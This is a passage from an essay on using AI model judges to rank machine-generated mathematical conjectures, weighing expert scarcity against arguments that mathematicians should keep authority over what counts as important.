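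In the worked example, a conjecture right at the cut has about an 8% chance of being good. Reserving the 30 lowest places in the top group for disputed conjectures would therefore displace two or three good ones, so the exchange is worthwhile if more than about one in twelve of the disputed conjectures is good. Nobody seems to have measured that proportion. The organizer could measure it over a few batches and drop the reserved places if they yield nothing.

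This wouldn't help with conjectures that all the models wrongly reject, which only the random audit can find. Such rejections are likely to be fairly common because the models' errors are correlated.

### Who should have the last word

Braverman makes the strongest case for human judgment, arguing that most theorems are significant because people value them. Mathematical importance is therefore not a physical constant that a better instrument could measure. Models may help to explore and evaluate, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*." On this view, a model that perfectly predicted mathematicians' choices would still only be predicting them, and mathematicians could change their minds. Braverman argues that if someone invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold the same day, and mathematicians may likewise revalue proofs once machines can produce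 them easily.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also expect that mathematicians will be needed to formulate and prioritize questions, even though they accept that AI may eventually become better at this too. They argue that the purpose of mathematics is to expand human knowledge and understanding as well as to produce theorems. If so, even a conjecture that a model rates highly fails to serve part of that purpose when no person wants to understand it.

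The opposing view starts from the shortage of expert attention. Braverman estimates that the academic research community in the United States has roughly 8,000 mathematicians. Onda and colleagues' method might generate 566,000 conjectures from Lean's whole library, and giving each conjecture three reviews would require 212 reviews per mathematician. The filter from the worked example would reduce this to about 40, but the generator could produce another batch the next month.

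Models can already produce proofs faster than mathematicians can check them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that in the first round of First Proof, models solved perhaps eight of ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He warns that the profession isn't adapting. Kambhamettu and colleagues, whose own study used an unpaid volunteer as its expert, warn that large numbers of unvetted conjectures could also add to the load on reviewers and editors.

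Experts are also more available in some fields than in others. A small field may have only two possible judges, and the final decision on a borderline conjecture may depend on which of them is free that week. A model applies the same standard to every field, even if that standard is biased, and an organizer can test a model for bias much more easily than a panel.

Gangloff points out that an exploring program has to decide at every step which conjectures to try to prove first. A person can't approve thousands of such decisions an hour, so models will make most of them in any case.

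The two sides are partly talking about different things. Braverman's argument is about who sets the standard, while the argument from scarcity is about who applies it and gives no reason to let models set it. People can therefore keep the authority to decide what matters while models do most of the sorting, just as an editor sets a journal's policy without reading every submission.

But that authority can exist in name only. In the worked example, the model judge makes the final decision on more than 750 of the 1,000 conjectures, because neither the panel nor the audit covers them. Mathematicians remain in charge only if the audit is large enough to find errors and they can change the cut or replace the judge when it does. Rejected conjectures should also stay in a searchable public archive, so that a mathematician with an unusual interest can find one that the judge ranked 900th.

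If mathematicians see only the conjectures a model judge selects, their taste may gradually narrow, because it comes partly from what they read. Researchers will use their ratings to train and test the next judge, so after a few rounds, people and models might agree very well because both learned from the same narrow selection. Braverman's condition is that a community can serve as a credible reference point only if plenty of its members are actively doing mathematics. That matters here because panelists who also find and pose their own problems have a source of taste that the judge doesn't control.
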